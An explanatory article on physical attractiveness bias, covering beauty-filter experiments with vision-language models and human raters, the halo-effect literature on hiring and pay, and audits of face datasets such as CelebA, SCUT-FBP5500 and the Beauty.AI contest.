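# Physical attractiveness as a bias in AI decisions, and how it interacts with gender, age and race

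## What attractiveness bias is and how an AI model comes to judge a face

Attractiveness bias is the tendency to judge people differently depending on how attractive they look. Psychologists have documented it in people since the 1970s, in settings that include hiring, teaching, elections and criminal sentencing. AI models that process images can show it too. Many of these models will answer when a user gives them a photograph and asks what the person in it is like, although a face is poor evidence of character.

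In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) showed seven models portraits of 462 people with neutral expressions and asked whether each person was confident or insecure. The models saw each portrait in its original form and after a beauty filter (photo-editing software that makes a face look more attractive while the person stays recognisable). One model, LLaVA 1.5, picked "confident" in 39% of its answers about the original portraits and in 84% of its answers about the filtered ones. Each person's clothes and plain background were the same in both versions.

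### Bias, halo effect and lookism

The LLaVA result is an example of the attractiveness halo effect, in which attractive people get credit for unrelated good traits, such as honesty or intelligence. The slogan for this effect, "what is beautiful is good", comes from a 1972 experiment. Attractiveness bias is the broader term and covers a shift in any direction. Gulati and colleagues found that when DeepSeek, another model in the same study, had to choose between "honest" and "sleazy", it picked "honest" slightly less often for the filtered faces (82% of the time) than for the unfiltered ones (84%), which is attractiveness bias but not a halo effect. If a model guesses "salesperson" over "product inspector" more often for filtered faces, that is also attractiveness bias, even though the shift is neither flattering nor unflattering.

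Lookism means unjust treatment of people because of their looks. A casting agency that prefers good-looking applicants for a modelling job shows attractiveness bias, but most people would not call it unjust. An employer who rejects an accountant because of the photograph on her application is a much clearer case of lookism. When software makes the rejection, it is called "algorithmic lookism". An experiment can show that a model is biased, but whether a particular use of that model wrongs anyone depends on what the decision is for.

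Photographs get into automated decisions in several ways, often without anyone asking about looks. In some countries applicants attach a photograph to their résumé, so a recruiter who gives an AI model the whole file includes the photograph. Video interviews also show the face, and Gulati and colleagues cite a 2019 press report on the consumer-goods company Unilever's use of AI to assess job interviews. Software that reads a candidate's or customer's whole profile page can take in their picture too. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) describes how concern over what GPT-4 might say about people's faces led Be My Eyes, an app for blind people that uses the model, to stop answering questions about pictures of people for a time.

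### From photograph to answer

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. In a typical design, an image encoder cuts the photograph into small square patches and turns them into lists of numbers. A connecting layer then converts those lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model processes them together with the question and computes how probable each word or piece of a word is to come next. These probabilities determine the answer. If the question permits only "(a)" or "(b)", the answer depends almost entirely on which letter gets the higher probability.

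Such a model doesn't need a separate step to measure attractiveness or confidence. If a person's looks affect its answer, it is because the numbers that describe the face change the probabilities of the words the model might choose. Researchers therefore can't find the bias by reading the program and have to test for it with experiments.

The confident-or-insecure test is a forced-choice question, with two permitted answers and no neutral option. Gulati and colleagues left out a neutral option because it would have made the bias harder to measure. Models tend to favour an answer partly because of where it appears in the question, so the researchers put each question in four different orders and ran every version three times with different random settings. A face's choice score is the share of these twelve answers that pick the designated option, from 0 to 1. The score shows which way a model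 leans when it has to answer, but not how often it would have declined to choose.

CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI first released in 2021, does something simpler. It writes no text; it scores how well an image and a phrase match. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the web together with the text that accompanied them. At each step CLIP received a batch of 32,768 images and their 32,768 texts, shuffled in effect, and had to work out which of the roughly one billion possible pairings were the real ones. One encoder turns each image into a vector (a list of numbers) **i**, another turns each text into a vector **t**, and the score for a pair is the cosine of the angle between them:

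cos(**i**, **t**) = (**i** · **t**) / (‖**i**‖ ‖**t**‖)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training raises the score for the real pairs and lowers it for all the others.

Researchers get a social judgement from CLIP by scoring how well a face matches a phrase. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) used phrases such as "a photo of a friendly person". The raw score needs a baseline because some faces match any phrase about a person better than others do. Hausladen and colleagues found that "a photo of a person" scored higher for Asian women and lower for Black men than for every other group they tested, so they subtracted the score for this neutral phrase. Wolfe and colleagues instead subtracted the score for an opposite, for example "outgoing" minus "shy". They avoided "not outgoing"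 because CLIP handles negation badly and may match "a photo with no apples" to a picture of apples.

How CLIP classifies a face also depends on which labels it is given. Radford and colleagues had it classify photographs of faces using labels that included race and gender categories, three crime-related terms and four non-human terms such as "gorilla". It gave 35% of the children aged three to nine a crime-related or non-human label. When the researchers added the label "child", the figure fell to 4.3%. Answers to forced-choice questions need to be read with the same caution, because the researcher chooses the options there too.

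Many multimodal models, including LLaVA 1.5, use CLIP's image encoder to process images, and several image generators use its text encoder to interpret prompts. Any association between looks and character that CLIP has learned could carry over to either kind of system.

### What captions can teach

A model can learn to associate attractive faces with traits such as trustworthiness even though few captions state that link. Suppose that pictures captioned "successful entrepreneur" mostly show well-lit, well-groomed, conventionally handsome people, and that pictures captioned "suspect" are mostly police photographs. A model trained only to match pictures with captions will use any visual feature that helps, which here would include attractiveness. A multimodal model can also learn the association from the text used to train its language component, which contains many stereotypes about beauty.

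There is good evidence that models learn links of this kind for gender from captions. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender of people in a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. For each of more than two thousand words for social roles, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they calculated how often captions containing the word accompanied pictures of women and how often they accompanied pictures of men. They then measured how strongly CLIP models trained on that collection associated the same words with female or male faces. In a linear fit, the gender balance in the collection explained between 57% and 71% of the variation in the models' associations, depending on the test photographs. Results for the image generator Stable Diffusion were similar.

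Crime words show a similar match. Girrbach and colleagues found men 57% more common than expected in pictures with crime-related words in their captions. Four years earlier, Radford and colleagues reported that OpenAI's CLIP gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of male faces and 9.8% of female faces. OpenAI trained its CLIP on a different, unpublished collection, so this is only a parallel. Radford and colleagues also ran CLIP on official photographs of members of the US Congress. It labelled the men "executive" and "doctor" more often, and used words about hair and appearance more often for the women.

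Captions are likely a source of attractiveness bias too, though this route has been measured less thoroughly than the one for gender. The gender result is itself a correlation across words; Girrbach and colleagues did not retrain a model on altered captions to see whether the bias changed. Their results on race were inconclusive because too few captions paired the words with people who were not white. Looks are even harder to label at that scale. The most direct support comes from Wolfe and colleagues, who compared 43 CLIP models with human ratings of the same faces. The more people agreed about an impression, the more closely CLIP reproduced it, as one would expect if shared impressions appear regularly in captions. "Attractive" was among the impressions it reproduced. The composition of the data seems to matter as well as the amount. *Data Matters Most*, an audit that compared CLIP with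 OpenCLIP, a counterpart trained by the same method on other data, reports in its abstract that a larger encoder reduced gender skew in CLIP and increased it in OpenCLIP.

### Three ways to test for it

The simplest test is to have human raters score photographs of different people for attractiveness, then check whether the model's answers differ between the high scorers and the low scorers. But the two groups will also differ in other ways, which could explain any difference in the answers. Hausladen and colleagues point out that if younger people smile more in photographs, a model that rates smiling faces as warmer will appear to favour the young. When they varied one feature at a time, changing the smile moved CLIP's scores more than changing the person's age did, and changing the lighting moved them about as much as changing the age.

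Editing one person's picture removes most of these differences. The edited picture is called a counterfactual image, in which one feature changes and the rest is meant to stay fixed. The beauty-filter test uses such images. Human raters found 96.1% of the faces more attractive with the filter and none less attractive, which suggests that the edit worked as intended. But an edit rarely changes only one thing, and Gulati and colleagues acknowledge that beauty filters also make people look younger and even out facial features across racial groups. Part of any "attractiveness" effect may therefore be an effect of apparent youth.

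The remaining option is to generate faces to specification. Hausladen and colleagues used a set of 18,000 such images. Its makers started from 100 artificial faces, produced six versions of each (Asian, Black and white, as a woman and as a man), and then varied age, smile, lighting and pose step by step. Human raters checked the results. The set does not vary attractiveness, but other researchers have generated attractive and unattractive faces. Image generators have their own biases, however, so a request for an attractive face may also produce a younger or whiter one.

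### Significance, effect size and interaction

Whichever test they use, researchers compare two sets of answers and ask how large the gap between them is (effect size) and whether it could be due to chance (statistical significance). The usual measure of significance is the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if looks made no difference.

LLaVA's rise on "confident" and DeepSeek's dip on "honest", the two results from the beginning of this section, both have a p-value below 0.001, but they differ greatly in size. The rise is from 0.39 to 0.84, or more than five of the twelve answers about an average face. The dip is from 0.84 to 0.82, or about one answer in fifty. With 462 faces in each set, even a tiny shift is unlikely to be due to chance if it is consistent enough. Counting the questions that show a "significant" effect gives both results equal weight, so the count is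 a better measure of how widespread a bias is than of how strong it is. To compare effects measured on different scales, researchers often use Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of the scores. Wolfe and colleagues treat values above 0.8 as large.

Sex, age and race are protected attributes, meaning that the law forbids discrimination based on them. Attractiveness mostly is not, which is a reason to ask whether a bias about looks affects some protected groups more than others. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one attribute depends on another. In an invented example, a beauty filter raises the choice score for "professional" from 0.40 to 0.70 for women and from 0.50 to 0.60 for men. Women gain 0.30 and men gain 0.10, so the average gain of 0.20 describes neither group. A researcher who tested only the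 original photographs would report a bias against women, but one who tested only the filtered photographs would report a bias against men. If both groups had gained 0.20 instead, there would be a bias about looks and a bias about gender, but no interaction.

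## The halo effect in human judgement, from 1972 to the age of beauty filters

Psychologists described the halo effect half a century before they applied it to beauty. In 1920 Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist, examined the ratings army officers had given their men. The officers had scored qualities such as physique, intelligence, leadership and character separately, yet the scores correlated more closely than Thorndike thought plausible. He concluded that each officer had let his overall impression of a man influence every score.

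Karen Dion, then a graduate student at the University of Minnesota, asked whether a face alone could create such an impression. *Stereotyping Based on Physical Attractiveness* (Dion, 1990) traces the question to an earlier study of looks and dating by Elaine Walster and colleagues. Dion wondered whether good looks worked partly by changing what people believed about qualities they could not see.

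For *What is beautiful is good* (1972), Dion, Berscheid and Walster recruited 60 students, 30 men and 30 women, and told them that the study tested how well people could "read" a stranger from a photograph. Each student opened three envelopes, which held pictures of an attractive, an average-looking and an unattractive person of about the student's own age. The students rated each person's personality and predicted how that person's life would go. They expected attractive people to have more desirable personalities, better jobs, better marriages and happier lives, but they did not expect them to be better parents. The pattern did not depend on the combination of the student's sex and the sex of the person in the picture.

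The students saw three faces of plainly different attractiveness and knew nothing else about the people, so they had little except looks to judge by. The experiment therefore showed that the stereotype exists, but could not show how much looks matter when a judge has other information. Most of its questions were also about good qualities. In *When beauty may fail*, Dermer and Thiel (1975) ran a modified version with 40 women as raters, grouped by their own attractiveness. How favourable the judgements were depended on the rater's own looks and on the trait. The women also rated attractive people as more egotistical, and later researchers found similar results for vanity and materialism.

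### Which traits the halo covers

By the early 1990s there were enough experiments for a meta-analysis, which pools separate studies to estimate an average effect. Alice Eagly and colleagues published one in 1991 and concluded that the beauty stereotype was moderate on average but varied a good deal between studies. Much of the variation came from what researchers had asked raters to judge.

*The effects of physical attractiveness on job-related outcomes* (Hosoda, Stone-Romero and Coats, 2003) summarises that review together with a 1992 meta-analysis by Alan Feingold. Attractiveness had a strong effect on how socially skilled and sexually warm people seemed, a moderate effect on perceived intelligence, dominance and mental health, and a weak effect on perceived integrity and concern for others. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Physical Attractiveness* states more bluntly that people do not see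 the beautiful as more honest, modest or caring.

Eagly and colleagues explained the pattern with implicit personality theory, the idea that everyone holds assumptions about which traits go together. Most people associate attractiveness strongly with sociability but only weakly with honesty. An AI model that rates attractive faces as no more honest than others may therefore match people on a trait where the human halo effect is weak, and a test that measured only honesty ratings could miss a strong bias on other traits.

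Most of these experiments used photographs of strangers. *Maxims or Myths of Beauty?* (Langlois, Kalakanis and colleagues, 2000) reported 11 meta-analyses that included studies of people who had met or knew each other. Raters largely agreed about who was attractive, both within and across cultures. People judged attractive adults and children more favourably and treated them better, including those they knew. The evidence is thinner for work than for social life. Hosoda and colleagues point out that the estimate for judgements of occupational competence after real interaction rested on five studies.

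Good looks can also count against someone. In a meta-analysis of mock trials, Ronald Mazzella and Alan Feingold found that jurors recommended lighter punishment for attractive defendants in cases of robbery, rape and cheating, but slightly harsher punishment in cases of negligent homicide. One suggested reason is that people hold them to a higher standard.

### Hiring and pay

Hosoda and colleagues looked for experiments on work. From 76 candidate studies they kept 27 in which researchers had varied how attractive an applicant or employee looked and then asked for a judgement such as suitability, hiring or promotion. Of the 62 effect sizes in these studies, 55 favoured the attractive person. The weighted average was *d* = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.41. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size places the average attractive candidate above about 64% of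 the unattractive ones. This advantage can easily decide between two similar applications but will rarely make up for a poor one.

The average effect was somewhat smaller among professionals such as recruiters (0.31) than among students (0.40), but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect also persisted when raters had relevant information about the candidate. It was 0.34 in those cases and 0.44 when raters had only irrelevant details, such as hobbies. That difference just missed significance (*p* = 0.06), but Hosoda and colleagues still suspected that relevant information reduces the bias, because they had coded information crudely, as either relevant or not.

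The effect was larger when each rater saw several candidates (0.40) than when each saw one (0.26). Hosoda and colleagues attribute this to contrast, since an attractive face stands out more beside a plain one, and note that real recruiters also compare candidates. But part of the gap may come from how *d* was calculated. For studies in which each rater saw both attractive and unattractive candidates, Hosoda and colleagues divided the effect by the spread of the differences within raters, which is often smaller than the ordinary spread of scores and so makes *d* larger.

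Studies from 1995 to 1999 found a smaller bias than those from 1975 to 1984. Employers may have become more aware of the problem, or later researchers may have used different methods. The 0.37 average covers a quarter of a century that ended before profile photographs were common online.

The standard estimates for wages come from a 1994 paper by the economists Daniel Hamermesh and Jeff Biddle, who used North American surveys in which interviewers had rated people's looks. Plain people earned 5% to 10% less than average-looking people, while good-looking people earned more than average by a slightly smaller margin. The effects were at least as large for men as for women. Unlike the hiring experiments, these surveys measure real earnings, but they are weaker evidence that looks cause the difference, because workers who differ in looks may also differ in health, confidence or skill. Experimenters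 can avoid this problem by attaching different photographs to the same application.

### Why attractive people do better

There are four main explanations for why employers favour attractive people, and more than one may be true. Employers may wrongly believe that attractive people are more capable. They may prefer attractive company, regardless of what they believe about ability. Good looks may themselves make workers more productive, for instance if customers buy more from an attractive salesperson. Or attractive people may in fact be more able on average, and employers have noticed.

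The trait ratings point to a stereotype, because a taste for attractive company does not easily explain why people think an attractive person in a photograph is intelligent. Productivity does not explain the ratings either. If productivity explained the effect of looks on pay, beauty should raise pay mainly in jobs where looks are useful. Hamermesh and Biddle found that better-looking people did tend to work in such jobs, but that the effect of looks on pay was mostly independent of occupation, which they took as a sign of discrimination by employers.

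The hardest explanation to test is that looks and ability are truly linked, because the stereotype itself could create the link. Langlois and colleagues describe how people expect more of those who are attractive and act on that expectation, for example when a teacher gives an attractive child more attention. The child responds to the better treatment and gradually develops the skills and confidence the teacher expected. By adulthood the stereotype is partly accurate, although looks had no connection with ability at first.

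Evolutionary theories reverse the order, treating attractiveness as a sign of health and good genes. On this view, attractive people really do have better qualities, and others respond to those qualities. Both accounts predict that attractive people will behave somewhat differently, so a correlation between looks and behaviour can't show which is right. But social theories imply that standards of beauty should differ between cultures, so the cross-cultural agreement that Langlois and colleagues found favours the evolutionary theories. That agreement doesn't settle the origin of the stereotype about character, because people could agree on who is attractive and still be wrong about what attractive people are like.

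### Are attractive people more intelligent?

*Good-looking people are not what we think* (Feingold, 1992) reviews the stereotype and tests it directly by comparing looks with measured traits. Raters believed that attractive people were more sociable, dominant, mentally healthy and intelligent. Correlations between looks and measures of personality and mental ability were generally trivial. However, attractive people were less lonely, less socially anxious, more popular and more socially skilled, so the stereotype is least inaccurate about social life, where it is also strongest.

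Feingold found a correlation of 0.04 between looks and intelligence in adults, which means that looks account for less than 0.2 per cent of the differences in intelligence between them. Linda Jackson and colleagues initially found a larger effect in adults (*d* = 0.24) in a 1995 meta-analysis that Langlois and colleagues discuss, but the effect fell to 0.02 when Jackson's team removed selected studies. In children, the effect was 0.41.

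Satoshi Kanazawa argued in 2011 for a much stronger connection, using large national samples. Attractive British children scored 12.4 IQ points higher, a correlation of 0.38. In the United States the correlation was 0.13. The British figure has an obvious weakness because the children's teachers had described their looks, and knowing which pupils did well may have affected how attractive they seemed.

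He et al. (2022), in *What is good is beautiful (and what isn't, isn't)*, found that information about a person's moral character changed how attractive the face seemed to raters. Their experiment did not test intelligence, so it shows only that a reverse halo is possible in Kanazawa's data.

Later studies that measured intelligence and attractiveness separately gave little support to the idea that attractive people are more intelligent. In 2015 Dorian Mitchem and colleagues found no relationship between intelligence and facial attractiveness in a large sample of twins and their siblings. In 2016 Sean Talamas and colleagues tested how well people could judge academic performance from the faces of 100 university students. The judgements became more accurate when the researchers statistically removed the influence of attractiveness.

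Attractiveness and intelligence may be weakly correlated in some populations, especially among children. Even by Kanazawa's American figure, looks would account for less than 2% of the variation in intelligence. An employer or a model that estimates an adult's intelligence from a face is therefore relying on something close to noise.

### When gender, race and culture change the effect

The best-known claim that beauty can harm a career is called "beauty is beastly". Madeline Heilman and colleagues proposed that attractiveness makes a woman seem more feminine and a man more masculine, and that employers then compare the candidate with their idea of the job. If they think a management post requires masculine qualities, an attractive woman will seem a worse fit than a plain one, while an attractive man will seem a better fit. Heilman's experiments in 1979 and 1985 found this penalty for attractive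 women.

The pooled evidence did not support this. Hosoda and colleagues sorted the experiments by the candidate's sex and by whether the job was typed as male, female or neutral. The average effect favoured attractive candidates in every category, ranging from 0.30 to 0.45. The overall effects for men (0.40) and women (0.32) did not differ significantly. At the time, only Heilman's studies had reported harm to attractive women.

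In 2010 Stefanie Johnson and colleagues found support for a narrower version of the claim, in which attractiveness hurt women who applied for male-typed jobs where people thought appearance unimportant. An average over all male-typed jobs could hide this penalty. Overall, the evidence suggests that attractiveness usually helps women at work but may harm them in a limited set of jobs.

Hosoda and colleagues report that looks affected perceived intellectual competence more for men and perceived sexual warmth more for women. A woman and a man can therefore benefit equally from their looks overall but be credited with different traits, which are not equally useful at work.

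Race also matters, at least for income. In 2021, Ellis Monk, Michael Esposito and Hedwig Lee used nationally representative American data to study whether the returns to looks differ by race and gender. After statistical controls, the earnings gap between people rated most and least attractive was similar to or larger than the gap between Black and white Americans. Among African Americans, it was also similar to or larger than the gap between men and women. Other people rated each person's attractiveness, so the scores may already reflect racial bias in standards of beauty. Controlling for attractiveness in such data could therefore hide some racial discrimination.

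The halo effect seems mostly similar across cultures. A study by Carlota Batres and Victor Shiramizu, described in *What is beautiful is still good* (Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), covered 45 countries in 11 world regions and used faces from four ethnic groups. Faces rated as more attractive were also rated higher on most of the desirable traits, including confidence, emotional stability, intelligence, responsibility and trustworthiness. The range of countries and faces makes it unlikely that the halo effect is peculiar to American students. But the study compared different people's faces, which may have differed in more than attractiveness.

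### The same people with and without a beauty filter

Researchers had tried to solve that problem since the 1970s by showing raters the same woman with and without make-up. These studies usually used very few models, and the raters were often male students. Some studies found a halo effect and others did not. Beauty filters allow the same comparison on a much larger scale and for both sexes.

Gulati and colleagues did this with the 462 portraits that later served to test AI models. Of these, 300 came from the Chicago Face Database, with 25 men and 25 women in each of six groups: Asian, Black, Latino, white, Indian and mixed-race. The other 162 came from FACES, a collection of white people in three age groups. The researchers ran every photograph through a filter from a selfie app with more than 500 million downloads. The filter changes the skin, eyes, nose, chin, cheekbones and lips. Together,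 the original and filtered versions made 924 images. Other researchers can get the original photographs and the ratings, but the team's agreement with the app's provider does not allow it to share the filtered versions publicly. Gulati calls the collection AHEAD in a 2025 doctoral thesis, *Judging Books by Their Cover*.

The raters were 2,748 adults, almost equally divided between men and women. Each saw ten people, five of them filtered, and no one saw both versions of the same person. The researchers did not tell the raters about the filter. Every image received at least 25 sets of ratings on scales from 1 to 7, and the main analysis used the median rating for each image.

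After filtering, average attractiveness rose from 3.57 to 5.01, and the share of faces scoring 5 or more rose from about 17% to about 75%. Ratings of intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability and happiness also rose. Gulati and colleagues report significance tests for these traits but not average gains. The approximate gains in the table were calculated from their regression lines, which always pass through the averages. The slope is how many points a trait rating differs, on average, between faces one point apart in attractiveness.

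| Rating | Average gain with filter | Slope, original faces | Slope, filtered faces | Variation explained by looks, original | Variation explained by looks, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness | 1.4 | – | – | – | – |
| Intelligence | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 33% | 4% |
| Trustworthiness | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 18% | 7% |
| Sociability | 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 36% | 32% |
| Happiness | 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 26% | 19% |

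The traits rank in much the same order as in the older meta-analyses, with a large effect on sociability and a small one on trustworthiness. A filter cannot make anyone more intelligent, so the half-point gain on that trait is an error by the raters, whether or not looks and ability are related in the population. The gain is also about as large as predicted from ratings of the original faces, where the slope of 0.30 multiplied by a 1.4-point gain in attractiveness gives 0.4. The difference in perceived intelligence between attractive and unattractive strangers therefore seems to be an effect of appearance itself, and not just a by-product of other differences between them.

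Across the original faces, attractiveness had a correlation of about 0.57 with perceived intelligence, compared with Feingold's 0.04 for measured intelligence. The first figure is somewhat inflated because medians remove disagreement between raters and because the researchers deliberately included many of the most and least attractive faces in the Chicago collection. Still, the raters relied on looks far more than the weak link with measured intelligence justifies.

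### Does the halo fade when everyone is attractive?

The filter helped unattractive faces most and narrowed the differences between people. With the filter applied, attractiveness explained much less of the variation in perceived intelligence. Gulati and colleagues suggest that the halo effect saturates, so that beyond a certain level, extra attractiveness does little to raise perceived intelligence or trustworthiness. Among the 79 people who scored at least 5 without the filter, it significantly raised ratings of sociability and happiness but not of intelligence or trustworthiness.

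Saturation could explain some of the failed make-up studies. In a 1980 experiment, the models came from *Cosmopolitan* magazine and may already have been attractive enough to get the full benefit. But the evidence from the 79 faces is only suggestive, because a small group makes any effect harder to detect and these faces had less room to become more attractive.

The researchers propose that filters might reduce the bias in judgements of intelligence and trustworthiness. That could work only if nearly everyone used one. A single applicant with a filtered photograph would gain an advantage over the others, and applicants who declined to use a filter would fall behind. Even then, bias in judgements of sociability would remain a problem, because the slope there hardly changed.

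### How the filter affected men and women

The beauty filter raised ratings of attractiveness and happiness more for women's faces than for men's (1.53 points against 1.34 for attractiveness). With the filter, women scored higher than men on every trait except intelligence.

Median intelligence ratings did not clearly differ between men's and women's faces, with or without the filter. A second analysis used the individual ratings and adjusted for how attractive each rater had found the face. At equal attractiveness, women were rated less intelligent than men, and the gap was wider for filtered faces. The two results are compatible because women were rated more attractive, which should have raised their intelligence ratings above the men's but did not.

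*What is Beautiful is Still Good* reports in its appendices that this gap grew by 331% among male raters and 159% among female raters. Such percentages depend heavily on how small the gap was at the start. In the discussion, Gulati and colleagues write that men judged women less intelligent with the filter than without it. Their analysis doesn't establish this, because they rescaled the ratings of original and filtered faces separately, and they themselves warn against comparing the two scales directly. It is safer to conclude that the filter widened the gap between men and women.

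Both sexes benefited from the halo, but the filter helped women less than men on the trait that matters most in many jobs. This is an interaction between attractiveness and gender.

### What else the filter changed

According to *What is Beautiful is Still Good*, raters judged filtered faces to be 5.87 years younger on average than unfiltered ones. The reduction was 2.3 years for young people, 11 for middle-aged people and 7.7 for old people. It was also larger for women (6.9 years) than for men (4.9).

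Looking younger probably explains little of the change in these human ratings. Once the researchers accounted for attractiveness, perceived age explained less than 1% of the variation in any of the four traits. Older faces also tended to be rated as more intelligent and trustworthy, so looking younger should have lowered those two ratings, but both rose. Youth may have contributed somewhat to the sociability ratings, which were higher for younger faces. An AI model might weigh age differently from people, so the human result cannot rule out an age effect in the model's ratings.

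The filter also made women look more feminine by almost a full point on the seven-point scale, compared with a third of a point for men. This seriously complicates a test of whether someone looks like a nurse or an engineer, because a shift towards "nurse" might be a response to greater femininity rather than to attractiveness.

Raters identified a person's ethnic group slightly more accurately with the filter than without it, which suggests that the filter did not make ethnic groups harder for people to tell apart. Gulati and colleagues found no significant effect of ethnicity on attractiveness and no clear differences between ethnic groups on the other traits. But they asked raters to compare each person with others of the same race and gender, which would tend to remove average differences between races from the scores. The null result is therefore weak evidence that raters had no racial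 bias. The raters were also mostly white (about 83%), and most lived in Britain or the United States.

### Filtered photographs in real decisions

People may judge a face differently when they have a decision to make and reason to be suspicious than when they rate it in isolation. Markus Appel and colleagues showed 241 women Tinder profiles of men with and without filtered photographs. The women found the filtered men more attractive but less trustworthy. Attractiveness mattered more to them, so the filter still increased their interest in a date. In the larger study of neutral portraits, the filter had slightly raised ratings of trustworthiness, which suggests that the setting can reverse this effect.

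Jonas Kunst, Julia Kirkøen and Omar Mohamdain ran two experiments on beauty filters in hiring, with managers in an American context. In the first, 223 managers assessed white applicants for a job as a social worker or an IT specialist. The filter made applicants more hireable for both jobs and helped women more than men. IT is a stereotypically male field, so "beauty is beastly" would not predict this result either. Applicants of both sexes seemed more competent with the filter, but only the men seemed warmer.

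The second experiment added race. In it, 212 managers assessed Black and white applicants for a human resources job. The filter helped Black women substantially, Black and white men less, and white women only slightly. It increased the perceived competence of Black applicants, particularly Black women, but not of white applicants. Perceived warmth rose for every group except white women.

In both experiments, changes in perceived warmth and competence explained part of the gain in hireability, as the stereotype account predicts. The rest may reflect unmeasured beliefs or a preference for attractive colleagues. It is harder to explain why white women gained more than white men in the first experiment but less in the second, which involved a different job. Studying only one occupation, or averaging over Black and white applicants, could therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about whom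 a more attractive photograph helps.

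## From beauty-scoring software to models that absorb impressions from the web, 2015 to early 2025

To build early beauty-scoring software, researchers collected photographs, asked people how attractive each face was, and trained a program to reproduce the answers. In 2006 a group at Tel Aviv University tried this with two sets of 92 photographs. *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017), which combines a history of such software with new tests, puts the group's accuracy at no more than 65%. Much larger collections, including CelebA and SCUT-FBP5500, followed once photographs of faces were easy to gather online.

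### The "Attractive" tag in CelebA

CelebA, released in 2015, contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) built it to train software that recognises facial features, as they describe in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*. Every photograph has 40 yes-or-no tags. Most refer to something visible, such as glasses, a moustache or grey hair, but one is "Attractive".

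The paper credits the tags to "a professional labeling company" without further detail. One of its authors later said, in emails cited in *Server, server in the cloud*, that the labellers were 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30 from mainland China, who worked over three months. "Attractive" in CelebA therefore records what a small group of young Chinese adults thought of international celebrities. CelebA's documentation doesn't describe how the labellers settled doubtful cases or how consistent they were.

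About half the photographs have the tag, so random guessing would be right about half the time. Liu and colleagues' program was right about the tag in 81% of the test photographs and about glasses in 99%. In the 2017 tests, a simpler network detected glasses with 93% accuracy but did no better than chance on "Attractive". *Server, server in the cloud* took this as a sign of how complex attractiveness is, and found no clear relation between "Attractive" and the other 39 tags.

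A later audit suggests otherwise. In *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, Park and He (2026) trained a model on only the other 39 tags, with no photographs. It predicted "Attractive" correctly 79% of the time, almost as often as Liu and colleagues' program did from the pictures, although the two teams used different test images. Much of what software can learn about this tag therefore seems to be captured by a short list of features. Youth, lipstick, heavy make-up and a smile generally raised the prediction, while grey hair, glasses and a double chin lowered it.

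The tags also relate to attractiveness differently for women and men. Park and He grouped tags that tend to occur together and estimated how often photographs in each group were tagged "Attractive". (CelebA's labellers assigned sex from appearance.) In the group that combines youth, make-up and jewellery, 75% of women and 28% of men were tagged "Attractive". In the group that combines signs of age, extra weight, facial hair and neckties, 6% of women and 10% of men were. Women were tagged "Attractive" more often overall, but their rate fell far more between the first group and the second. Few women were in the second group, and they may have differed from the men there in other ways, so the figures do not isolate the effect of age or weight. When Park and He trained separate models for the two sexes, smiling raised the predicted attractiveness of women and lowered that of men.

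Researchers on algorithmic fairness nevertheless used CelebA's "attractive" tag as a convenient stand-in for a real decision. *Fairness GAN* (2018) treats "attractive" as the outcome, as it might treat "hired", and sex or skin tone as the protected attribute. A method can equalise how often women and men receive such a tag and still hold women to a narrower standard. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) presents the first detailed check of the tags for errors, seven years after the release of CelebA, which had become the most-used dataset in its field. Better labelling cannot fix the "attractive" tag, because whether someone is attractive has no correct answer, unlike whether they are wearing glasses.

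### Scores from 1 to 5

*SCUT-FBP5500* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2018) replaced the yes-or-no tag with a scale from 1 to 5. The dataset contains 5,500 front-facing photographs of people aged 15 to 60 with neutral expressions: 2,000 Asian women, 2,000 Asian men, 750 white women and 750 white men. Sixty volunteers aged 18 to 27 scored every face. About a tenth of the faces came up twice, and volunteers whose two sets of scores disagreed too much had to rate them again. The average of the 60 scores served as the true value for training.

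The best neural network that Liang and colleagues tested produced scores that had a correlation of 0.90 with that average. Its typical error was 0.23 points, whereas the scores that individual volunteers gave a face usually had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.7. The network's scores therefore predicted the group's average better than most individual volunteers' scores did. A simpler program that received only 18 ratios between points on the face, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, reached a correlation of 0.67 at most. Facial proportions carried only part of the information, and the rest came from things like skin, hair and expression.

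A high correlation of this kind measures agreement with the raters. The volunteers were all under 28, although some of the people they rated were 60, and a network trained on their scores will repeat any preference they had for young faces. *Person Perception Biases Exposed* (2020), which used the collection to train its own beauty predictor, warns that the volunteers' biases may have shaped the scores. The predictor was also slightly less accurate when trained and tested on white faces alone, probably because the collection had fewer of them. Researchers later used beauty predictors to score faces produced by image generators, so these problems could affect that work too.

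### Beauty.AI

In 2016 Youth Laboratories ran Beauty.AI, an online beauty contest judged by software. Contestants sent in selfies, and several algorithms that developers had submitted in a parallel competition assessed features such as wrinkles, symmetry, blemishes and apparent age. Of the 44 winners, 36 were white, according to Quartz's *When artificial intelligence judges a beauty contest, white people win*. According to Privacy International's *AI-judged beauty contest picks disproportionate number of white winners*, six winners were not white. All six were Asian, and only one had visibly dark skin.

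Reports also disagree about the number of entrants. A *Guardian* article reprinted by Haverford College gave about 6,000, while Quartz gave 600,000. The larger figure fits better with what the organisers told the magazine Motherboard, in a report held by the AI Incident Database, that 40,000 entrants (7%) were from India.

According to the same report, 75% of entrants were white Europeans. If the software had picked winners at random, about 33 of the 44 would have been white. The actual number was 36 to 38, and a surplus of three to five could easily be due to chance, so the list of winners that caused the public outcry is weak evidence of racial bias.

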